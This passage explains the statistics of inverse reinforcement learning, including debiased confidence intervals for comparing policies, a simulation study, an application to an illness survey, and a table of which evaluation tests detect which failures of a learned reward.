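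The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Halving the squared error takes four times as much data with two dimensions and 64 times as much with ten. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* also proves that no method can improve on this dependence on N, even if it knows f. When the transition probabilities are unknown, approximating them adds an error whose bound includes a factor of 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 for γ = 0.9 and 198 for γ = 0.99.

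### Confidence intervals for what a reward is used for

An analyst who only wants to compare two policies does not need to choose a reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the logarithm of the expert's policy as a pseudo-reward. Replacing it with any other reward compatible with the expert's policy shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the difference between two policies' returns stays the same. The table compares always choosing state 1 with always choosing state 2 in the earlier example, starting from state 2.

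| Discount factor | Reward | Return, always state 1 | Return, always state 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Log of the policy | −16.09 | −2.23 | 13.86 |
| 0.9 | f = (0, 10) | −6.09 | 7.77 | 13.86 |
| 0.5 | Log of the policy | −3.22 | −0.45 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | f = (0, 10) | 6.78 | 1.55 | −5.23 |

At the expert's discount factor of 0.9, the two rewards agree on the difference. At 0.5, they disagree about which policy is better. Van der Laan and colleagues stress that the result holds only for the expert's discount factor and transition probabilities. Prediction for a changed road map requires an additional assumption that selects one reward, such as a known reward for one action in each state.

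The log of the policy must still be estimated from data, and flexible learners smooth their estimates, which introduces a bias. Suppose an expert chooses between two actions 80% and 20% of the time, but the learner estimates 70% and 30%. For a new policy that uses both actions equally, the true average pseudo-reward is ½(log 0.8 + log 0.2) = −0.916, but the estimated average is ½(log 0.7 + log 0.3) = −0.780.

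The correction compares the estimate with the recorded choices. For each choice, it divides the new policy's probability by the estimated one and subtracts 1. If the estimate were right, these numbers would average zero. Here, with plenty of data, they average

0.8 × (0.5/0.7) + 0.2 × (0.5/0.3) − 1 = −0.095

Adding this to −0.780 gives −0.876, to within rounding, so the error falls from 0.136 to 0.041. If the learner had estimated 75% and 25%, the correction would have reduced the error from 0.079 to 0.013. The remaining error shrinks roughly as the square of the learner's mistake, so with enough data it becomes negligible next to the sampling error. Tasks with several steps need a further correction, based on how far the estimated values are from satisfying the Bellman equation, with more weight on states the new policy would visit more often.

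van der Laan and colleagues tested this in a simulated environment with four actions, repeating each experiment 300 times. They estimated the value of a fixed policy and the value of a softmax policy that the agent would choose after a restriction on its actions. A correct 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time.

| Target | Trajectories | Bias without correction | Bias with correction | Coverage of 95% intervals |
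|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| New softmax policy | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| New softmax policy | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

For the fixed policy, the bias of the uncorrected estimate grew with sample size, while the spread of the estimates fell from 0.111 to 0.048. With 10,000 trajectories, an interval around the uncorrected estimate based only on this spread would have included the true value only about 60% of the time. The corrected intervals were still somewhat too narrow for the new softmax policy with 2,500 trajectories.

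They then applied the method to 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 American survey. During each episode, an employed person decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They estimated what would happen if nobody could see a doctor during the first three days. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected discounted number of visits fell by 0.225 per episode, with a 95% interval from 0.197 to 0.253. The average pseudo-reward rose by 0.379, with an interval from 0.285 to 0.473.

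That rise doesn't show that the patients would be better off. This measure of value counts the reward but omits the entropy term, which in the economists' model is the benefit people get from circumstances the observer can't see. If an expert chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20%, removing the rarer action raises the average pseudo-reward from −0.50 to −0.22. The soft value, which includes the entropy term, falls from 0 to −0.22 because the expert has lost an option that was sometimes the best one.

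The intervals also depend on the assumed discount factor. To estimate individual rewards, van der Laan and colleagues set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero. At the start of an illness, the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor was 0.18 with a discount factor of 0.90 and 0.86 with a factor of 0.99. The 95% intervals, −0.08 to 0.43 and 0.35 to 1.37, barely overlap. They account only for sampling error at a given discount factor, not for uncertainty about which factor is right.

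The same limitation applies to the softmax rule. Both *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* and van der Laan and colleagues assume that the expert is soft-optimal, and their methods correct or bound the statistical error under that assumption. If the expert is impatient, misinformed or more careful in some states than in others, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong reward.

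### Which test detects which failure?

| Test | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-likelihood | A policy that fits accidents of the sample | A wrong cost that produces the right policy |
| Feature difference | Unfinished training or, on held-out data, errors in the averages | Behaviour that the features don't measure |
| Route agreement | A wrong most likely route | Wrong probabilities |
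| Return under a known reward | A poor policy | A poor cost behind a good policy |
| Expected value difference | Costly errors in the test environment | Errors that matter only elsewhere |
| Retraining from scratch | A cost that guides only the policy trained with it | Whether the cost or the training algorithm failed |
| Changed starts or dynamics | Overfitted costs and misleading shaping | Errors exposed only by changes nobody tried |
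| A second expert with a different environment or discount factor | Misleading shaping, and a wrong model of the experts if no reward fits both | Differences too small for the sample to show |
| EPIC distance | Differences beyond scale and shaping | Opposite preferences, if the rewards agree on impossible events |
| STARC distance | Different rankings of policies in one environment | Differences that appear only in other environments |
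| Debiased confidence interval | Too little data for a firm conclusion | A wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the expert |
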